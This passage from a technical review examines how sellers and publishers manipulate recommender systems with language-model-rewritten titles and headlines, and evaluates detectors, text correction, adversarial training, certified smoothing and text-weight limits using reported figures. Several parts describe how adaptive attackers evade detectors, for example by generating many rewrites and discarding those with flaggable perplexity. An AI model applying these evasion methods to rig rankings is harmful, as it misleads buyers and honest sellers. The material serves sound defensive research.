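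To reach a precision of 90 per cent with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, one-thirtieth of GuardAgent's rate on Amazon. Such a low rate is difficult to measure, because a test with 1,000 honest texts would produce only one false alarm on average. Researchers would need many thousands of honest texts for a reliable estimate.

### Honest sellers who use language models

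All these false positive rates come from older collections of product listings, business names and news, most of which people probably wrote without a language model. Many sellers may now use a language model to translate or tidy up their descriptions. A detector that mainly recognises machine-written text would flag those descriptions too.

The effect on precision could be large. As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of honest sellers use a language model and that the detector wrongly flags 40 per cent of their listings, but only 3 per cent of other honest listings. The overall false positive rate is then 10.4 per cent. With a recall of 0.88 and 1 per cent of listings manipulated, precision falls from 23 to 8 per cent. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a test on honest machine-written text that could provide measured values.

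RewriteDetection's promotion score could help if it had enough weight, because it measures an effect on the ranking as well as machine authorship. But an honest rewrite can also raise an item's rank, perhaps because the original text was unclear.

GuardAgent's test raises the same difficulty, since one of its six attacks asks a chatbot to make a title more attractive. In the published example, the chatbot added "Top-notch" to the title of an electric guitar and dropped the brand name and the word "Beginner". An honest seller could make the same request and get the same title. Because the attacker and the honest seller would differ only in intent, a detector that sees only the text cannot distinguish them.

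Other attacks use phrases common in honest advertising. In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe attacks that add psychologically persuasive sentences, such as a claim that most customers choose the product. They call for urgent work on detecting fake text written by language models, but such a claim could be true, and an honest seller might well write it.

A platform might do better to check whether a listing's claims are true, which is closer to what buyers care about and doesn't penalise sellers for using a language model. None of the detectors above does this. A detector may flag TextSimu's sentence about quad-milled soap as machine-written, but it would do so whether or not the claim was true. Checking the claim would require the manufacturer's specifications or a similar source.

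### Attackers who adapt

Detectors usually do best against attacks included in their training data. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on three attacks on a search engine, and these classifiers detected the same attacks very well but did poorly on attacks left out of training. They also found that giving a classifier the search query as input can make detection worse. The classifier may learn to recognise relevance, which attacks imitate, and then flag unmanipulated documents because they are relevant to the query. A detector for recommenders could make a similar mistake if it learned to treat popularity with readers as a sign of manipulation.

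An attacker who knows how the detector works can also change the attack to avoid it. Yoo and colleagues tested their density detector against a version of TextFooler that keeps editing after the classifier's answer has changed, so that the text's vector moves further into the wrong class. The detector's AUC on long film reviews fell from 0.977 to 0.947. After they adjusted the classifier using 80 manipulated texts that the detector had caught, the AUC rose to 0.956.

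Avoiding one detector made the attack slightly easier for other detectors to catch. The perplexity detector's AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.790, and the word-frequency detector's from 0.871 to 0.879, probably because the stronger attack changes more words. When Yoo and colleagues gave the attacker almost complete knowledge of the density detector, the attack could evade it, but the texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. Mozes and colleagues found a similar trade-off in preliminary tests. When they allowed only substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much less successful.

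Attackers who rewrite the whole text may give up less to avoid detection. A language model can write many fluent versions of a description, and the attacker can discard those that a detector would flag. Perplexity is especially easy to check in advance because anyone can calculate it with a public model. The remaining versions might promote the item less, but LANCE's detector, RewriteDetection and GuardAgent have not been tested against an attacker who selects texts this way.

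GuardAgent is designed to keep learning, so it could revise its rules after such an attack. But it needs correctly labelled examples, and a platform can label only the manipulated listings it finds. If the detector misses a new kind of attack and reviewers read only flagged listings, the missed examples never reach the step that revises the rules. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged listings could find some of them. But if 1 per cent of listings are manipulated and the detector misses 12 per cent of those, reviewers would have to read about 800 unflagged listings, on average, to find each manipulated one.

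## Defences: correcting text, training encoders and limiting the weight of text

A platform can make manipulating text less rewarding, even when it can't detect the manipulation, by correcting text before encoding it, training the encoder to respond less to rewording, or giving text less weight in the score. Each defence can also remove information that the recommender needs. Yang and colleagues note that most existing defences are designed for recommenders that rely on click records or images, so there is still little evidence on how well defences work against manipulated text.

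### Correcting the text

Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot to correct spelling, grammar and word-substitution errors in the titles that their four attacks on RecFormer had produced. The table shows how much of each attack's gain in exposure the corrections removed.

| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 86% | 88% | 77% |
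| TextFooler (synonyms) | 3% | 35% | 20% |
| BERT-Attack (words that fit the context) | 28% | 29% | 24% |

Correction works well on typos and punctuation because these leave clues. Given a title $t'$, a corrector looks for the original title $t$ that maximises

$$P(t)\, P(t' \mid t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that someone would write $t$ in the first place, and $P(t' \mid t)$ is the probability that $t$ would turn into $t'$. Hardly anyone would write "Little ePople" on purpose, and "Little People" is the only likely title that resembles it. The chatbot restored that title exactly, and its exposure returned to the original value.

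A fluent synonym leaves no such clue. When TextFooler changed "Nutrition" to "Nourishment" in the title of a hair conditioner, an honest seller could have written the new title. Most titles containing "Nourishment" presumably had that word from the start, so a corrector that changed it to "Nutrition" would usually be wrong.

The chatbot sometimes damaged titles further. TextFooler had turned a children's "Smart Tablet" into a "Canny Table", and the chatbot changed that to a "Canine Table". Exposure barely changed (0.0756 instead of 0.0768). In another title, the chatbot kept the substitute "Inhabitants" but changed "Fun Park" to "Comic Park", and exposure fell from 0.0702 to 0.0586. Some of the reduction in exposure for word substitutions may therefore come from damage to the rest of the title rather than from undoing the attack.

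Ranking accuracy hardly changed, but the chatbot had only manipulated titles to correct. A platform that doesn't know which titles have been manipulated would have to correct all of them, and unmanipulated titles contain many brand names, such as "Fun-2-Learn", that look like mistakes.

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, describe an earlier method that hides words in a text and has a language model fill the gaps. This can replace a synonym that looks normal. But the language model guesses the hidden words from context, so it could also overwrite a product's true size or material.

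Their own method, RETURN, cleans a user's history instead of an item's text, using records of which items people tend to buy together. If a history contains a skirt, a tie and high heels, and few people buy ties with the other two, RETURN deletes or replaces the tie. It cleans the history several times and combines the resulting recommendations. This could limit the damage after a misleading title has attracted clicks, but it doesn't stop the item from ranking highly in the first place.

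Keeping old versions of each text would be a more direct remedy. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* calls for checks on where item text came from. A platform that still has the title with "Nutrition" can see that the seller changed it and compare how the two versions rank. This wouldn't work for new listings, which have no earlier version.

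### Adversarial training

Ordinary training reduces the loss on each text as its author wrote it. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version that an attacker could substitute:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x') \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the recommender's parameters and $A(x)$ for the set of permitted edits to text $x$. Training alternates between the inner step, which finds the edit that most harms the current recommender, and the outer step, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that harm.

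The defence depends heavily on the choice of $A(x)$. Searching through real rewrites is slow, so many methods shift the text's vector directly, by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. If the user vector has length 1, this can change a dot-product score by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an unclicked article could gain 0.1 while the clicked article loses 0.1, so training pushes the clicked article's score to lead by more than 0.2. However, a real edit may move the vector much further than $\varepsilon$.

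In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training on a short-video recommender. Their attack, REAP, promotes new videos to people with unrelated interests. It searches combinations of cover captions, hashtags, stickers, crops and colour changes, using up to 200 queries per video. They measure a video's gain in rank in percentile points, so a gain of 29 points moves a video from the middle of the ranking to about the top fifth. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality and is higher when the right videos are near the top of the first ten.

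| Training | NDCG@10 | Gain, main attack | Gain, new keywords and fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0475 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 16.4 | 10.0 |

AMR and UAT-MC both shift vectors. AMR nearly eliminated the gain from the main attack but reduced ranking quality by 36 per cent. Neither method gave any protection against keywords and fonts that the researchers had held back. If the researchers had tested only the main attack, AMR would have looked effective despite the loss of ranking quality.

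Wang and colleagues' own method, strategic training, uses edits that a creator could really make. They prepared 12 edited versions of a video for each audience. Every three rounds, training selects the version that the current recommender scores highest and penalises any difference between that version's score and the original's. The method reduced both gains by 44 per cent and ranking quality by 14 per cent.

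The penalty has to apply to falls in the score as well as rises. When the researchers penalised only rises, the recommender learned to lower the scores of edited videos in general. Repeating a video's own title on its cover cost the video 40 percentile points, compared with 10 under ordinary training and 7 with the two-sided penalty.

On a hybrid recommender that also had learned vectors for established videos, strategic training cut the main attack's gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points, while NDCG@10 only fell from 0.0530 to 0.0524. Recall of new videos dropped by about 5 per cent. This result is an exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a recommender that uses titles and covers can't become insensitive to them without losing quality.

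Most of REAP's gain doesn't depend on what the added words mean. On one undefended recommender, the attack gained 32.0 points with captions and hashtags chosen to suit the audience and 25.7 with random words.

### Training on rewritten headlines

Chen and colleagues use a related method, called PACT, to defend news recommenders. They collect rewrites of the training headlines from 16 combinations of language model and rewriting method, including versions of LANCE and ATR, and discard those that fail their checks on meaning. Each time a headline comes up in training, PACT picks one of its rewrites at random and adds a penalty to the usual loss for predicting clicks:

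$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{click}} + \lambda \left( \frac{s(u, \tilde{x}) - s(u, x)}{\tau} \right)^2$$

The two scores are for the same reader $u$, one with the rewritten headline $\tilde{x}$ and one with the original $x$. The scale $\tau$ is the typical spread of scores, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. Each update needs only one rewrite because PACT, unlike adversarial training, doesn't look for the worst one.

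The table shows how many places LANCE's rewrites gained on average. SheepDog and Source Bias also train on rewrites. SheepDog was adapted from fake-news detection, and Source Bias was designed to reduce recommenders' preference for machine-written text.

| Defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| SheepDog | 713 | 1,693 | 534 |
| Source Bias | 632 | 1,758 | 565 |
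| PACT without LANCE rewrites | 299 | 1,354 | 128 |
| PACT | 205 | 1,271 | 50 |
| PACT, with LANCE retrained against it | 213 | 1,249 | 47 |

PACT was the best defence on all three recommenders, even when it was trained without LANCE rewrites and tested on headlines written by a language model from a family it had never used. NRMS remained by far the easiest to attack, and the attack on it kept more than half of its original gain.

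The last row gives results for an attacker who knows the defence. Retraining LANCE against the defended recommender hardly improved the attack. But the attacker wrote only one version of each headline and never checked the article's resulting rank. Between 52 and 55 per cent of these versions still moved their articles up. An attacker who could try several versions and keep the best would probably gain more than the averages in the table, but the experiments don't cover this case.

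PACT also seems to penalise ordinary rewording on two of the recommenders. When a language model rewrote an article without any feedback from the recommender, the article fell by about 98 places on undefended NAML and 310 with PACT. On LSTUR, the fall grew from 384 to 565 places. (These figures are calculated from the average ranks that Chen and colleagues report.) On NRMS, an article rewritten this way rose by 196 places without PACT and 91 with it.

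A recommender that ignored rewording would average close to zero, but Chen and colleagues treat lower values as better, even below zero. When they compared training pools on LSTUR, the full pool of 16 sources averaged −198 over three attacks, and the 12 sources that use only prompts averaged 19. They rate the full pool higher, although the smaller pool led to more equal treatment of original and rewritten headlines.

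### Keeping apart texts that differ in meaning

PACT's penalty pulls together the scores of texts that say the same thing. A more complete loss would also push apart texts that say different things. If $r(x)$ is the vector of text $x$, one such loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{click}} + \lambda_1 \left\| r(x) - r(x^+) \right\|^2 + \lambda_2 \max\left(0,\; \mu - \left\| r(x) - r(x^-) \right\| \right)^2$$

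where $x^+$ is a paraphrase of $x$ and $x^-$ is an edit that changes its claim. The last term is positive until the two vectors are at least $\mu$ apart.

Without the last term, an encoder can reduce the penalty by ignoring the words. In the extreme case, it gives every text the same vector, so all paraphrases match perfectly. The click loss rules out this extreme by requiring clicked articles to score higher than others, but it preserves only the distinctions that help predict clicks in the training data. If readers clicked equally often on "May Benefit Heart Health" and "May Not Benefit Heart Health", the click loss doesn't train the encoder to keep them apart. Errors in checking the rewrites add to the problem. If many supposed paraphrases drop the word "moderate", the encoder learns to ignore quantities.

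The last term applies to vectors rather than scores because a change of meaning doesn't always call for a change of score. Someone who follows heart research, for example, may want to read both headlines. A change of meaning matters more often with products, such as the 50-piece and 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzles. A recommender can tell the two puzzles apart only if their vectors differ.

Strategic training includes a term similar to this second half. It replaces half of a video with footage from one popular with a particular audience, then requires the video's vector to move towards that audience by at least a set margin. When Wang and colleagues removed this term, ranking quality and the attack's gain stayed about the same. They don't report how the removal affected the response to real changes of content, which the term is supposed to protect.

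Both kinds of training can also discard useful information about style. Suppose one reader's clicks justify a score of 0.8 for a dry headline and 0.4 for an excited version, and another reader's clicks justify the reverse. If both versions must have the same vector, the recommender can't reflect either reader's preference, and might give both versions a compromise score of 0.6 for everyone. Style can also indicate genre or quality. A reader may recognise a romance novel from its breathless description even if the word "romance" never appears, and careless spelling can be an accurate sign of a careless seller.

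Chen and colleagues found that PACT changed ranking quality only slightly. NDCG@10 fell by 0.84 per cent on NRMS and 0.30 per cent on NAML, and rose by 0.51 per cent on LSTUR. The test data included LANCE's 300 rewritten headlines, but most of the news was unedited, so ordinary use would probably give similar results. The recommenders trained with PACT had also trained for two rounds more than the undefended ones, which could hide part of any loss in ranking quality. An average over all readers doesn't show whether those with strong preferences about style were affected more than others.

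### Certified defences

A defence that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one, as AMR did. A certified defence comes with a proof that no edit of a specified kind can change the result.

Randomised smoothing obtains such a proof by running the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and taking a vote. In one version, each copy keeps a few words and masks the rest. The coffee headline ("New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health") has ten words, so there are 120 ways to keep three of them. Suppose a classifier labels 102 of these copies as health news. If an attacker replaces one word, the 84 copies that mask it stay the same, and the labels of the other 36 may change. At least 102 − 36 = 66 copies are therefore still labelled health news, which is a majority, so replacing any single word cannot change the final label.

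If the attacker replaces two words, only 56 copies stay the same and 64 may change. The guaranteed number of votes falls to 38, and the certificate no longer holds. In general, if a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $d$, the share of copies that may change is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This certificate covers changes of meaning as well as changes of style. It guarantees that replacing "Heart" with "Liver" does not change the label, which is harmless if the label is "health" but not if the label should name the organ.

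Smoothing over synonyms avoids this problem. It makes each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from that word's list of synonyms. If "benefit" and "help" have the same list, headlines that differ only in these words produce the same random copies with the same probabilities, so the vote is the same. If the lists share only 80 per cent of their words, replacing one word can change the vote by up to 20 percentage points, and replacing two by up to 36. The guarantee depends on the lists being accurate. If "waist" were listed as a synonym for "size", the method would certify TextFooler's mistake.

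Interval bounds are the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take under any permitted edit, and calculating them requires no random copies. Suppose the words in the headline "Coffee may protect heart" have equal weights and scores of 1.0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. "Coffee" has no synonyms, and the permitted words score 0 to 0.1 in place of "may", 0.1 to 0.3 for "protect" and 0.7 to 0.8 for "heart". The headline's score must then lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so no combination of synonyms can lift it above an article that scores 0.56.

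With attention, the weights vary too, so the bounds must allow for combinations of weights and vectors that no real edit produces. Like the mathematical bounds on self-attention, they can be too loose to use. Wang and colleagues calculated a worst-case bound for a recommender in which titles and covers could change only the attention weights on video frames. The bound allowed gains of 46 to 50 points, but their attack achieved only 13 to 15.

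### Why label certificates don't carry over to rankings

A classifier's label stays the same as long as one class keeps its majority, but a small rise in score can move an item past hundreds of others in a ranking. Suppose a book recommender averages its predicted ratings, from 1 to 5, over the masked copies of a ten-word title. Replacing one word can change the ratings of 30 per cent of the copies by up to 4 points each, so the certificate only guarantees that the average will rise by no more than 1.2. ATR moved its target books far up the list with a rise of only 0.14.

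A platform could instead ask a yes-or-no question about each copy, such as whether it would put the article in a particular reader's top 50. If 18 of the 120 copies would, replacing one word can raise that number to at most 54, which is still a minority. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only one reader and one edited article. If an attacker rewrites 300 headlines at once, the competing articles also change, and the reader's history may change too. The recommender would also have to judge every article from three words at a time, which would probably make it much less accurate.

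Neither form of smoothing helps against whole-text rewrites. If an attacker replaces eight of the ten words, every copy that keeps three words contains at least one new word, so all 120 copies may change. LANCE and TextSimu also change the length of the text, which a formula for replacing words doesn't cover.

### Relying less on text

A platform can reduce the effect of text on the score instead of making the encoder more stable. Oh and colleagues tested four recommenders against ATR's white-box attack. The attack raised the target books by about 52 places on AMR, which uses adversarial training, and 36 on FDSA, which relies heavily on item numbers. It raised them by more than 150 places on each of the other two.

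FDSA looks less secure near the top of the list, where the targets' share of top-20 places rose by a third, from 9.7 to 13.0 per cent. The tests assumed an attacker with full access to each recommender. But Oh and colleagues didn't test AMR without its adversarial training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed.

Oh and colleagues also excluded new items, so the results don't cover them. A recommender that gives item numbers a high weight ranks new products more or less at random, so honest sellers of those products lose the benefit of an accurate description.

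One compromise is to reduce the weight of text as an item collects clicks or purchases. With $n$ interactions and a constant $k$, the score could be

$$s = \frac{n}{n+k}\, s_{\text{number}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\, s_{\text{text}}$$

With $k = 20$, an edit that raises the text score by 0.2 raises the total by 0.2 for a new item, by 0.1 after 20 interactions and by 0.02 after 180. This makes established items hard to promote by rewording but leaves new ones as exposed as before. A seller could also relist an old product as a new item to restore the full weight of its text.

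Wang and colleagues propose a defence for new items, called Evidence-First Ranking, that limits the effect of titles and covers from the start. It calculates a vector $\hat{z}$ of length 1 from the frames of a new video, with any text in them blurred out, and adds a limited contribution from the title and cover:

$$z = \hat{z} + \gamma\, \sigma\, r, \qquad \|r\| \le 1, \quad 0 \le \sigma \le 1$$

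The vector $r$ comes from the title and cover, and $\sigma$ is a gate that should be small when these don't match the video. If the user vector has length 1, the title and cover can change the score for the frames alone by at most $\gamma$.

This gives a certificate that covers complete rewrites. If a video scores 0.30 from its frames and $\gamma$ is 0.02, its score can't exceed 0.32 whatever the creator writes. If 3,000 other videos score above 0.32 for this viewer, the video can't rank higher than position 3,001. The next table shows the effect of different limits. The certified gain is the largest average gain that any title and cover could achieve.

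| Limit $\gamma$ | NDCG@10 | Recall of new videos | REAP's gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0469 | 0.113 | 29.2 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.141 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.156 | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.170 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0.0454 | 0.164 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.02, REAP lost 81 per cent of its gain, and the recommender found more of the relevant new videos than before. Overall ranking quality fell by only 4 per cent because established videos kept their old recommender. In this dataset, titles and covers apparently did more harm than good for new videos. But on a second dataset, ignoring titles and covers lowered the recall of new videos from 0.0294 to 0.0252 with one encoder and made little difference with another.

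An attacker who knows this defence can edit the video itself. Replacing 5 per cent of it with footage from a popular video gained about 3 points, and replacing half gained about 24. The certificate doesn't cover such edits, and a recommender should respond to them somewhat, because the video's content has changed.

The defence works only if the platform has evidence that is harder to fake than the title, which news and shopping platforms have less often. A publisher writes the article as well as the headline, and a language model can rewrite both in seconds. A shop could rely on customers' reviews and purchases, but a new product has neither.
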